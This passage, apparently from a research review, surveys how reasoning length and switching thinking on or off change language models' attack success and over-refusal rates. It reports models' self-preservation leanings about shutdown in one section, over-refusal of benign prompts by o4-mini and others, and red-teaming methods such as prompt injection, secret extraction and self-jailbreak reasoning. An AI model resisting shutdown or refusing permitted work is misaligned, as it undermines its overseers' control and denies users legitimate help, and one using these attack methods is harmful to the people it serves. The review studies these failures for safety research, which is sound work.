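| Effort setting | Transferred prompts that succeeded | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

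At the lowest thinking setting, about one in 11 attack attempts succeeded, compared with one in 23 at the highest. Extra thinking roughly doubled the number of attempts an attacker would need on average, but a persistent attacker could still get through.

The differences between the middle settings are probably noise. If every attempt at a given setting had the same independent chance of success, an average over 20 successful attacks would have a standard error of about 2.3 attempts at the lowest setting and 4.9 at the highest. The gap between the averages at those two settings, 11.0 and 22.6, would then be about twice its standard error, so it is likely but not certain to be real. The gap between the two highest settings could easily be chance.

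The comparison of transferred prompts slightly favours the highest setting. The 80 prompts used at that setting included the 20 that had worked at the lowest setting, which may have been the weakest attacks. The prompts used at the lowest setting instead included the 20 that had worked at the highest. Some of the gap between 36% and 19% may come from this difference, although the attempts in the first phase show the same pattern. The test also had no benign prompts, so it did not measure over-refusal.

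### Requested effort and spent effort

Higher effort settings made the models safer on average. But Zaremba and colleagues found that within every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs that used the most computation than in runs that used a typical amount.

These two findings are compatible. The researchers choose the effort setting before the model sees a prompt, so differences between settings show the effect of asking for more thinking. The number of tokens that the model then uses also depends on the prompt and on how the reasoning goes. Zaremba and colleagues found that unusually long runs were often unproductive loops. An invented example shows how both findings can hold at once:

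| Effort setting | ASR in ordinary runs (95% of runs) | ASR in the longest runs (5% of runs) | ASR overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 11% |
| High | 4% | 25% | 5% |

In this example, raising the effort makes both kinds of run safer and more than halves the overall ASR. Someone who looked only at the high setting would see that the longest runs were about six times as likely to fail, and might wrongly conclude that the model should think less.

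In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of variation in thinking length with the same questions. In one set-up, they requested different amounts of thinking. In the other, they let the model choose how much to think, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. Some of the questions were trivial counting problems with distracting mathematics added. A typical one said that the reader had an apple and an orange, gave irrelevant probabilities and asked for the number of fruits.

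DeepSeek-R1's accuracy didn't fall when the researchers requested more thinking. When they left the length up to the model, its accuracy on questions with five distractors fell from about 70% in the shortest responses to 30% in the longest. For R1, a long response therefore seems to have been mostly a sign that something had gone wrong, rather than the cause. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% whether or not the researchers set the amount of thinking, which suggests that the extra thinking itself caused some of the errors. Its traces show it returning to the distractors after considering the simple answer.

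Models also follow requests for more thinking only loosely. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of tokens they requested and the number the models used.

OpenAI's testers found an attack prompt that made o1-mini and o1-preview think less than their settings specified. It was much more effective against o1-mini, and it also reduced that model's computation more. This is some evidence that thinking itself protects a model, although the added text could also have weakened the model in other ways. Developers can watch for this attack because unusually short traces are easy to detect. Most of the other attacks in the study did not shorten the models' thinking, and a few lengthened it.

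Longer reasoning doesn't protect a model if an attacker controls what it reasons about. Fu and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that attackers can also weaken refusals by lengthening a model's reasoning.

### Open models and harmful requests

OpenAI gave few details about how it varied the computation, and outsiders could not repeat the experiments exactly. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used budget forcing to vary the length of the reasoning trace from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

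The first test hid an unrelated instruction in the text the model had to process. QwQ-32B ignored it about 35% of the time with 100 thinking tokens and 75% of the time with 16,000. In the second test, users tried to trick the model into revealing a secret phrase from its instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret in about 60% of cases with the shortest traces and 80% with the longest. Most of the other models improved too.

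The third test used harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, and extra thinking made no clear difference. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests at every thinking length. Its refusal rate had plenty of room to rise, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the flat result.

Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to settle. Another possible explanation is that these requests came without a written rule, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The prompts in the first two tests included explicit instructions, such as not to follow any other instructions in the data. OpenAI had trained o1 to recall and apply a policy, which may be why more computation made it safer against published jailbreaks.

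The model may also have used the extra tokens to reason about something other than safety. Budget forcing makes it continue but doesn't direct it to consider safety. A long trace can contain little reasoning about safety, as it did in Wei and colleagues' tests with complex attacks. Another 10,000 tokens on how to carry out a request would probably not make the answer safer.

Other experiments found that longer thinking made answers to harmful prompts safer. R1-8B's answers became safer when Jiang and colleagues forced it to keep thinking, and Fu and colleagues found much larger gains when GPT-OSS-120B had to infer a harmful aim from scattered pieces of text. These gains were largest when the pieces were hardest to put together. Raising the effort setting from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning but improved safety less than raising it from low to medium.

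The kind of request could explain much of the difference. SORRY-Bench's plain requests state what the user wants, so the model has little to work out. In Fu and colleagues' test, the model had to work out the user's aim before it could notice the harm. But the two studies also used different models, graders and ways of controlling length. Neither varied effort on benign requests to check for over-refusal.

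Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, used the L1 models, which earlier researchers had trained to follow instructions about how long to think, such as "Think for 1,024 tokens". The original models were trained only on mathematics and science problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version did poorly on safety. Balaji and colleagues trained two versions further, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, rewarding safe answers and penalising the models for missing the requested length.

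The share of safe answers to 60 harmful prompts rose as the requested reasoning length increased from 512 to 3,600 tokens. Requesting a length is a cleaner test than cutting a reasoning trace short, because the model can plan for the length it has. However, one changed answer shifts the share by 1.7 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The researchers also did not measure over-refusal, which rewarding a model for safe answers can cause.

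They also reduced the computation by storing the model's parameters with less precision. With 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, safety fell by only 3 to 7 points. With 4 bits, the share of safe answers at 512 tokens fell from 40% to 10%. Two models that write equally long traces can therefore differ greatly in safety if one uses less precise parameters.

The GPT-OSS models date from 2025, and no published experiment seems to have varied how long a model released in 2026 thinks and measured how it responds to harmful requests. Current models are much more capable and had different safety training, so the size of the effect could have changed.

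### When other people can read the reasoning

These results concern the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning trace contained something an attacker wanted, such as a secret phrase or harmful instructions. By this measure, scores on every test fell as the models thought longer. R1-Qwen-14B's score on the hidden-instruction test fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000, and its score for keeping secrets fell by about 60 points. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40 points.

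The researchers explain the reversal with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a small chance p of revealing something unsafe, whatever came before it, then over n tokens

chance of at least one unsafe token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking dangerous content, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% after 100 tokens, 10% after 1,000 and 80% after 16,000. The real risk per token is unlikely to be constant, because a model may write little that is dangerous once its reasoning has reached a refusal. But the measure cannot improve as a trace grows, since later tokens can't remove an earlier leak. The reversal therefore shows that longer traces have more places where a leak can occur, not that the models reason less safely when they think longer.

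The damage a reasoning trace can do depends on what the attacker wants. If the trace contains a password or dangerous instructions, anyone who can read it gets them, even if the final answer withholds them. But an attacker who hides an instruction in a document usually wants to change what the model does, so a trace that mentions the instruction does less damage if the model doesn't follow it.

Hiding the reasoning trace removes only part of the risk. In one public contest that Wu and colleagues describe, people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that use software tools while they reason can also cause harm before they answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting open models write tool commands inside their traces. Phi-4-Reasoning avoided unsafe commands in every case with 100 thinking tokens, but in only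 about 87% of cases with 8,000. The tools weren't real, so the result shows a possible risk more than it measures how current agents behave.

### Models that misread the attack

Thinking about a rule helps little if the model misreads the input the rule applies to. In OpenAI's image tests, for example, attackers made tiny changes to photographs so that a model would misidentify what was in them. More thinking reduced the attack success rate against a version of o1 that accepts images from 46% to only 39%.

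In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that extra computation helps more when a model's training has prepared it for the kind of input under attack. They tested this on 200 of the altered photographs and their originals. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained in accuracy when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Training against altered images | Gain on original images | Gain on altered images |
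|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 10.5 | 5.0 |

The models with special training gained about as much on altered images as on the originals, and the others gained less. The difference is small for the first two models, where 3 percentage points amount to only six photographs. The two largest models had to choose among 1,000 possible labels instead of 30, so their gains aren't directly comparable with the rest. Still, their results suggest that size alone doesn't make reasoning useful against an attack.

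A stronger test compared two versions of one model that differed only in the component that reads images. McDonald and colleagues took a reasoning model that combines GPT-OSS-20B with such a component, and trained only that component to resist altered pictures. They used budget forcing to make both versions think for longer, which helped the trained version significantly but did little for the original. For a photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the trained version produced 28 mentions of the snout with 2,048 thinking tokens. With the same budget, the original produced four mentions, a conclusion that the snout was absent, and the wrong answer.

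The researchers also added computation without lengthening the reasoning, by repeating a protective instruction in the prompt. An attacker with access to the model's parameters then adjusted the image step by step until the model gave the wrong answer. Defeating Delta2 took an average of 63 steps with five copies of the instruction, compared with 25 without it. For the model with no special training, the average rose only from 6.2 to 7.4.

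None of these experiments involved harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals. If the same principle holds for text, longer thinking should protect a model most against attacks that resemble its safety training, and least against disguised requests unlike anything it has seen. Longer thinking would then help less with some of the requests that are hardest to judge.

### Longer thinking about being switched off

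Longer thinking can also change a model's behaviour when nobody is attacking it. Gema and colleagues gave several models 15 sets of questions about behaviour that could matter in advanced AI. One set had multiple-choice questions about how the model would feel about being switched off or replaced.

As Claude Sonnet 4 thought longer, the share of its answers in which it accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. That share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Trends on most of the other question sets were flat or noisy. With so many combinations of models and questions, a few clear trends could appear by chance, so the Claude result needs to be replicated before it can support a general claim about longer thinking.

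The traces give some idea of what changed. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4 usually denied having any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it often acknowledged a preference for continuing but discussed the decision in practical terms, such as whether a system was still useful. With 16,384 tokens, it wrote more about its own supposed feelings, used more emotional language, and often questioned whether the preference was real or only simulated. Its questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what it would do if someone tried to switch it off.

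## Thinking switched on compared with thinking switched off

Researchers study how thinking affects a model's safety in two ways. Some run the same model with thinking switched on and then off. Others compare a reasoning model with a sibling, a related model that answers without a reasoning trace. Siblings also differ in their training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of thinking. For example, DeepSeek built R1 and its chat model V3 from the same base model but then trained them with different data and rewards.

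### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Alibaba trained Qwen3 to answer both with and without thinking, which makes it well suited to this comparison. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak to three sizes of the model and used Llama-Guard to label the answers.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Increase in points |
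|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | 10.6 |

With 2,000 prompts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points. The increases for the smallest and largest models are therefore clear, while the one for the 14B model is borderline. The test had no benign prompts, so thinking may have made the models more willing to answer requests of every kind.

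Mao and colleagues also looked for where the reasoning went wrong by dividing each trace into three stages, in which the model identifies a risk, analyses it and chooses a response. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the model identified the risk, but later reasoning overrode that concern, which the researchers call self-jailbreak. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. In 57% to 59% of these cases, depending on the model, the reasoning was that a warning was enough to make a harmful answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, the trace settled on an innocent explanation for the request, such as that somebody asking how to build a bomb might be a student.

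The on-off test suggests that thinking contributed less to the harmful answers than it appears to in these traces. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave about three-quarters as many harmful answers as with thinking on, and Qwen3-14B gave about nine-tenths as many. The models would probably have complied with many of the same prompts without reasoning. Thinking could also have prevented harmful answers on some prompts, which the totals wouldn't show.

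The researchers then had the models rewrite the faulty parts of their traces and trained them on the rewritten traces. On 250 WildJailbreak prompts, Qwen3-32B's attack success rate fell from 35.2% to 3.2%, while its score on AIME 2024 stayed at about 82%. This is consistent with the overriding step causing harm. However, the training prompts were all harmful, so the model may have just learned to refuse more often. The researchers did not measure over-refusal.

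### An empty thinking block

The R1 models have no built-in way to turn thinking off, so Jiang and colleagues started each response with an empty thinking block. This had a large effect on R1-8B's safety. They also tried a block containing one sentence: "Okay, the user ask for this, I can answer it without thinking much." The table shows the share of safe responses to 250 WildJailbreak prompts for all six model sizes they tested.

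| Model | Empty block | One sentence | Default thinking | Forced longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 92.8% | 68.4% | 48.8% | 61.2% |
| R1-7B | 89.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 52.0% |
| R1-8B | 96.8% | 70.8% | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| R1-14B | 97.6% | 81.2% | 54.8% | 57.6% |
| R1-32B | 98.8% | 92.4% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| R1-70B | 98.8% | 94.8% | 67.2% | 73.6% |

Every model was least safe when its reasoning trace was the default length. Even a one-sentence trace made responses safer, although the sentence assumes that the model will answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that without a trace, a model relies on safety behavior learned earlier in training, while a very long trace gives it more chances to reconsider.

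An empty thinking block cut R1-32B's unsafe responses from 42.8% to 1.2%, a much larger drop than in Qwen3-32B, where switching thinking off cut harmful answers from 41.5% to 30.9%. Both tests used WildJailbreak prompts and a version of Llama-Guard. The drop may be larger in R1-32B because the unfamiliar empty block makes the R1 models refuse almost anything, which a test without benign prompts can't rule out.

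The researchers also scored the trace and the answer together, so an empty block removed text that could have counted as unsafe. That can explain only part of the improvement, because when they graded the answers alone, an average of 57.1% of the R1 models' answers to WildJailbreak prompts were safe with default thinking, far below the figures for an empty block.

### Early assessments of DeepSeek-R1

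After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, several groups compared it and its smaller versions with models that don't reason. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested two pairs of siblings. One was V3 and R1. The other was Llama-3.3-70B and R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training that Llama model on reasoning traces from R1. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. In this table, lower is better in every row:

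| Test | V3 | R1 | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-70B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, requests that break laws or company policies | 61.2% | 48.4% | 47.1% | 54.0% | 29.9% |
| Unsafe responses, help with cyberattacks | 85.4% | 92.6% | 72.9% | 77.7% | 19.1% |
| Unsafe responses, misuse of a tool that runs code | 17.8% | 50.4% | 29.6% | 56.8% | 4.6% |
| ASR, jailbreaks | 84.6% | 73.9% | 82.1% | 74.6% | 56.6% |
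| ASR, prompt injection | 34.3% | 40.2% | 25.1% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Full or partial refusals of safe prompts in *XSTest* | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |

In a prompt injection, an attacker adds text to the model's input to override its original instructions. The DeepSeek reasoning models R1 and R1-70B were worse than their non-reasoning counterparts, V3 and Llama, at resisting these attacks and at refusing cybersecurity misuse, but better at resisting jailbreaks. On the broad set of requests that break laws or policies, R1 was safer than V3, while R1-70B was less safe than Llama. Whether the reasoning model was safer therefore depended on the test and the pair of models compared.

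The differences between o3-mini and R1 were mostly larger than those between sibling models. Since both are reasoning models, the developer's safety training may matter more than whether a model reasons. However, o3-mini and R1 differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that safety training was the cause.

Jiang and colleagues also compared R1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B on 350 pairs of responses that their safety grader had flagged. GPT-4o judged the Llama response safer in 45.7% of the pairs and the R1-70B response safer in 32.3%. This fits Zhou and colleagues' results for requests that break laws or policies, but the comparison is a poor guide to how the two models usually behave because it includes only flagged responses.

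### Separating training from thinking

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, made both comparisons with some of the same models, so their results help to separate the effects of training and thinking. Their models included OpenThinker and s1.1, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5 chat models on reasoning traces from larger models. To turn thinking off, Zhao and colleagues placed the end-of-thinking marker directly after the user's request. GPT-4o counted refusals of plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT and of jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak:

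| Reasoning model | Plain: sibling | Plain: thinking on | Plain: thinking off | Jailbreak: sibling | Jailbreak: thinking on | Jailbreak: thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95% | 37% | 80% | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95% | 46% | 89% | 13% | 6% | 9% |
| s1.1-32B | 95% | 49% | 65% | 13% | 5% | 11% |
| R1-70B | 96% | 89% | 99% | 20% | 28% | 89% |
| QwQ-32B | not tested | 95% | 98% | not tested | 11% | 60% |

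OpenThinker-32B refused 46% of plain requests with thinking on and 89% with thinking off, while its sibling refused 95%. Most of the model's tendency to refuse had therefore survived training on reasoning traces, but the model failed to act on it when it reasoned. The comparison with the sibling alone would suggest that the training had erased much of that tendency. The s1.1 model recovered only about a third of its loss with thinking off, so in its case the training itself may have done more of the damage.

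R1-70B doesn't fit this account on jailbreak prompts. With thinking off, it refused 89% of them, while the corresponding Llama model refused only 20%, so the empty thinking block did more than restore the original model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, but they found that the empty block also cut R1-70B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 72% to 41%.

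In another test, GPT-4o summarised each model's trace, and the model then answered from the summary. R1-70B refused 31% of the jailbreak prompts this way and QwQ-32B refused 12%, almost the same as with their full traces. On these prompts, the content of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than its length. However, OpenThinker-32B's refusals of plain requests rose from 46% to 65%. GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some traces as it shortened them, so the increase may not come from length alone.

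### Five pairs of siblings

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) covers 18 models and, unlike most of this research, includes benign prompts throughout. In each of three runs, the researchers gave the models 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 benign prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as a refusal or compliance. Five of the reasoning models had a sibling for comparison. The last column shows the reasoning model's combined ASR and over-refusal rate (ORR) minus its sibling's, so a negative number means the reasoning model did better. Some differences are a point off because of rounding.

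| Reasoning model | ASR | ORR | Sibling | ASR | ORR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 14% | DeepSeek-V3 | 22% | 24% | −17 |
| QwQ-32B | 22% | 4% | Qwen2.5-72B | 25% | 3% | −3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 39% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3% | 32% | +13 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 11% | 46% | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 5% | 31% | +22 |
| o4-mini | 4% | 49% | GPT-4.1 Mini | 10% | 7% | +36 |

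The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. By that standard, the reasoning model was clearly better in one of the five pairs and clearly worse in two. On attack success rate alone, the reasoning model would have looked better in three pairs, including the one with o4-mini, which wrongly refused almost half of the benign prompts.

The ranking also depends on the relative weight of the two errors. If a harmful answer counts nine times as much as a wrongful refusal, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini score about the same. That weighting may be reasonable for requests about weapons but not for questions about medical procedures.

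The two Qwen3 models are the closest pair because they share a base model. When only one of them handled a prompt correctly, it was the Instruct model almost three times as often as the other. The researchers describe the pair as one model with thinking switched on or off, but they list it as two models, so differences in later training could explain some of the gap.

The study also sorted 2,844 reasoning traces by how the model handled the decision whether to answer. When the model treated the decision as difficult, it chose correctly on 81% of harmful prompts and 81% of benign ones. When it considered the request but treated the decision as obvious, it chose correctly on 61% of harmful prompts and 97% of benign ones. The difference held when the researchers compared traces from different models on the same prompts. But a model that already leans towards answering may be more likely to treat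 the decision as obvious, so the difference doesn't show that deliberation improves decisions. Models that deliberated more often also didn't always make better decisions. Qwen3-235B Thinking treated the decision as difficult in 85% of its traces and R1 in 68%, but R1 made far fewer errors.

In another test, the researchers told seven reasoning models to answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning. Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped producing visible reasoning. The combined error rate rose by 23 points for o4-mini and by 2 points for Gemini. The wording of the instruction could have caused o4-mini's decline, since R1, Qwen3-235B Thinking, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano got 17 to 31 points worse under the same instruction even though they continued to reason. The result is therefore only weak evidence that o4-mini needs its thinking to make good safety decisions.

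### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports safety results for two versions of one model that have different safeguards. According to its summary, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection. The summary does not separate these results by whether thinking was on or off.

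Other Claude models show different combinations of the two errors. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 responded safely to most single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Comparisons between model generations can't isolate the effect of thinking, and outsiders can't easily run on-off tests on the newest models because several of them always have thinking on.

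### Why the results disagree

Differences in the prompts explain some of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues tested the same models on two sets of harmful prompts, plain requests and jailbreaks, with the same grader. Turning thinking off raised OpenThinker-32B's refusal rate by 43 points on plain requests and 4 points on jailbreaks. It raised QwQ-32B's by 3 points on plain requests and 49 points on jailbreaks. A study that used only plain requests could have concluded that thinking affects OpenThinker-32B more than QwQ-32B, while a study that used only jailbreaks could have concluded the reverse.

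Over-refusal rates also depend on which benign prompts are used. The 18-model study included a test with 25 harmless requests from real users, all of which had set off OpenAI's content filter. o4-mini refused none of them, compared with 49% of the OR-Bench prompts. Even with so few requests, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The high over-refusal rate in the main comparison may therefore be a poor guide to how often ordinary users would be wrongly refused.

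The apparent size of the effect also depends on how responses are graded. When R1-70B answered WildJailbreak prompts with thinking on, Jiang and colleagues classed 67% of its responses as safe, while Zhao and colleagues found that it refused only 28% of such prompts. An empty thinking block raised the safe share by 32 percentage points and the refusal rate by 61. The studies used different samples of prompts, but they also measured different things, since a response can be safe without being a refusal.

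*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* checks the grader more directly. Leaving out responses on which two graders disagreed changed each model's combined error rate by an average of only 1.5 points. Phrase matching made a bigger difference. In one run that used it, R1's lead over V3 was only 6 points, and QwQ fell 14 points behind its sibling. R1's good result also depended on the sampling settings. In a smaller test with more random token sampling, its ORR doubled to 28%.

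Safety training is a plausible explanation, but it is harder to test. The 18-model study compared R1 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Both wrongly refused 8% of benign prompts, but R1 refused 85% of the harmful ones and the smaller model refused 65%. The researchers attribute the gap to the reinforcement learning in which DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmless responses. However, R1 has about 20 times as many parameters, so its size could also explain the difference.

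Jiang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by training R1-8B on two sets of safe responses to the same 40,000 prompts. Training on responses with reasoning traces raised the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 48.8% to 62.8%. Training on GPT-3.5 responses without reasoning traces raised it to 97.2%, but the model's score on a coding test fell from 40.4% to 17.4%. The same reasoning model can therefore look dangerous or very safe depending on its safety training. Different models wrote the two sets of responses, so reasoning was not the only difference.

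No one seems to have tested whether safety training changes the effect of switching thinking on, which would take an on-off test of the same model before and after training. So it isn't clear whether OpenAI's policy training explains why longer thinking made its o-series models safer while switching thinking on made Qwen3 less safe. The next section describes another on-off test, by Ri and colleagues.

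### How harmful the answers are

A vague hint and a complete set of instructions count as the same failure in an ASR. A reasoning model might give fewer harmful answers than its sibling, but each one might be more useful to an attacker. To examine this, Zhou and colleagues selected prompts that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models, which predict how helpful people would find a response. The answers from R1 and R1-70B scored higher than those from their siblings and were usually more detailed and better organised.

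The prompt selection makes the comparison of severity fair by removing differences in how often the models refuse. The scores are still an imperfect measure of harm, because a reward model may score long, neatly formatted responses higher and can't check whether the instructions would work.

A second test measured skill in simulated phishing conversations, in which each model tried to trick another AI model into revealing information or running malicious software. V3, R1 and R1-70B attacked in every conversation, and Llama-3.3-70B in 96% of them. A grader scored the models' persuasion, rapport and argument from 0 to 5.

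| Model | Persuasion | Rapport | Argument | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| R1-70B | 2.31 | 1.68 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| V3 | 2.58 | 1.70 | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| R1 | 3.78 | 1.86 | 3.03 | 2.89 |

Both reasoning models scored higher than their non-reasoning counterparts on every measure. The grader was Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models tested, but any bias towards its own conversations would have worked against this result.

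A lower ASR may not make up for more capable answers. In Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak test, R1's ASR was about 13% lower than V3's in relative terms, but its average phishing score was 33% higher. If the same difference in skill applied to jailbreak answers, and harm rose in proportion to the score, then

R1's expected harm relative to V3's = 0.87 × 1.33 ≈ 1.16

R1 would then do about 16% more harm in total despite failing less often. Neither assumption has much support, because a phishing score doesn't measure damage and skill at phishing may not carry over to other tasks. The calculation only shows why ASR alone can't determine which model is more dangerous.

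These all compare sibling models, so the extra skill could come from R1's training and not from its thinking on a particular request. The on-off tests of Qwen3, the R1 models and QwQ did not measure the severity of harmful answers. But Zhao and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 73% with thinking and 48% without it, which is a reason to expect an effect. If thinking improves harmful answers in the same way, switching it off would make some of them less useful even when the model doesn't refuse.

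## When in the reasoning the decision to refuse is made

Tests that turn thinking on and off show whether it changes the outcome, but not when the model decides to refuse or comply. A chat model without a reasoning trace has to decide by the first few words of its answer. A reasoning model could decide while it reads the prompt, partway through its trace, or as it moves from the trace to the answer. If the prompt alone usually determines the outcome, longer thinking can do little to change it.

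### Predicting a refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues tried to predict a model's final decision from its internal state at the start of the trace. They used the same four open-weight models and 2,500 harmful prompts as in their comparison of error rates, and enlarged the benign set from 2,885 prompts to 6,750. For each response, they recorded the final layer's state at the first thinking token, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that state whether the model would refuse. They tested the probe on prompts not used in training.

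The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe ranks a random response that ends in refusal above a random one that ends in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes scored between 0.840 and 0.948 when tested separately on harmful and benign prompts.

The probes' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses, was between 76.3% and 87.8%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because Qwen3-8B complies with 86.9% of the harmful prompts. A probe that always predicted compliance would have 86.9% accuracy on those prompts but only 50% balanced accuracy.

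A probe given only the first word of the trace did little better than guessing, so the signal is in the model's internal state rather than in the word. Probes at 20 points along the prompt performed poorly until near its end, where they improved sharply. The signal therefore appears at about the time the model finishes reading the request.

After the first word of the reasoning, the model's internal state depends only on the prompt and that word. The probe can learn which prompts tend to get refusals, but it can't distinguish two traces that share a prompt and first word but end differently. Even when the outcome is predictable, the model may not have reached it yet, just as the question "What is 17 × 24?" fixes the answer before anyone does the multiplication.

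The signal also weakens after the first token. The internal states of refusals and compliant responses were far apart at the start of the trace, closer together in the middle and far apart again at the end. Five other models, including Qwen3-32B, had the same dip in separation. The middle of the trace may be about other things, but the dip means a probe there would predict refusal less accurately than one at the first token.

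### After the first fifth of the trace

To find out how much the later thinking matters, Ri and colleagues generated eight traces for each prompt. They cut each trace after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final responses from every cut. If q is the share of refusals among the responses from one cut, then

continuation variance = mean of 4q(1 − q)

A cut that leads to refusal half the time (q = 0.5) has a value of 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. A cut that leads to refusal 95% of the time has a value of 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, and one that always leads to the same outcome has a value of 0. After the first 20% of the trace, the average value was below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further at later cuts.

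The researchers compare this with 0.875, the value expected if every response were a coin toss. That makes the result look stronger than it is for a model that rarely refuses. Qwen3-8B wrongly refuses 6.0% of the benign prompts. If it refused at that rate at random, regardless of the prompt and the trace, its expected continuation variance on benign prompts would be only about 0.20. Phi-4-Reasoning complies with 47.3% of the harmful prompts, and the same calculation gives 0.87, so a low value is much better evidence for that model.

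Ri and colleagues also compared responses with thinking on and off, but unlike most earlier studies, they used both benign and dangerous prompts. They sampled 32 responses per prompt in each setting and took the majority decision. The decision was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Where the decision changed, no model improved on both error rates, which are refusing benign prompts and complying with dangerous ones. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning generally more likely to comply, and GPT-OSS-20B generally more likely to refuse.

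The same trade-off appeared when the researchers varied the length of the trace. For most of the models, cutting the trace off at a later point tended to raise compliance with both harmful and benign prompts, so the later part of the trace affects some outcomes. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point changed little. GPT-OSS-20B answered fewer harmful prompts as it reasoned longer, but it also refused more benign ones. Some of the safety gains that Fu and colleagues got by running this model at higher effort may come from the same general shift toward refusal.

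### Changes of mind in the text

A reasoning trace often alternates between concerns about harm and reasons to help. Ri and colleagues tested whether these switches affect the answer. They sampled 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts and generated four traces for each. Three language models from different developers then labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Wherever a trace switched between refusal and compliance, the researchers cut it before and after the switch and generated 100 final responses from each cut.

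Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a switch, depending on the model. Most switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome:

| Model | Switches per trace | Switches per trace with a significant effect | Share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

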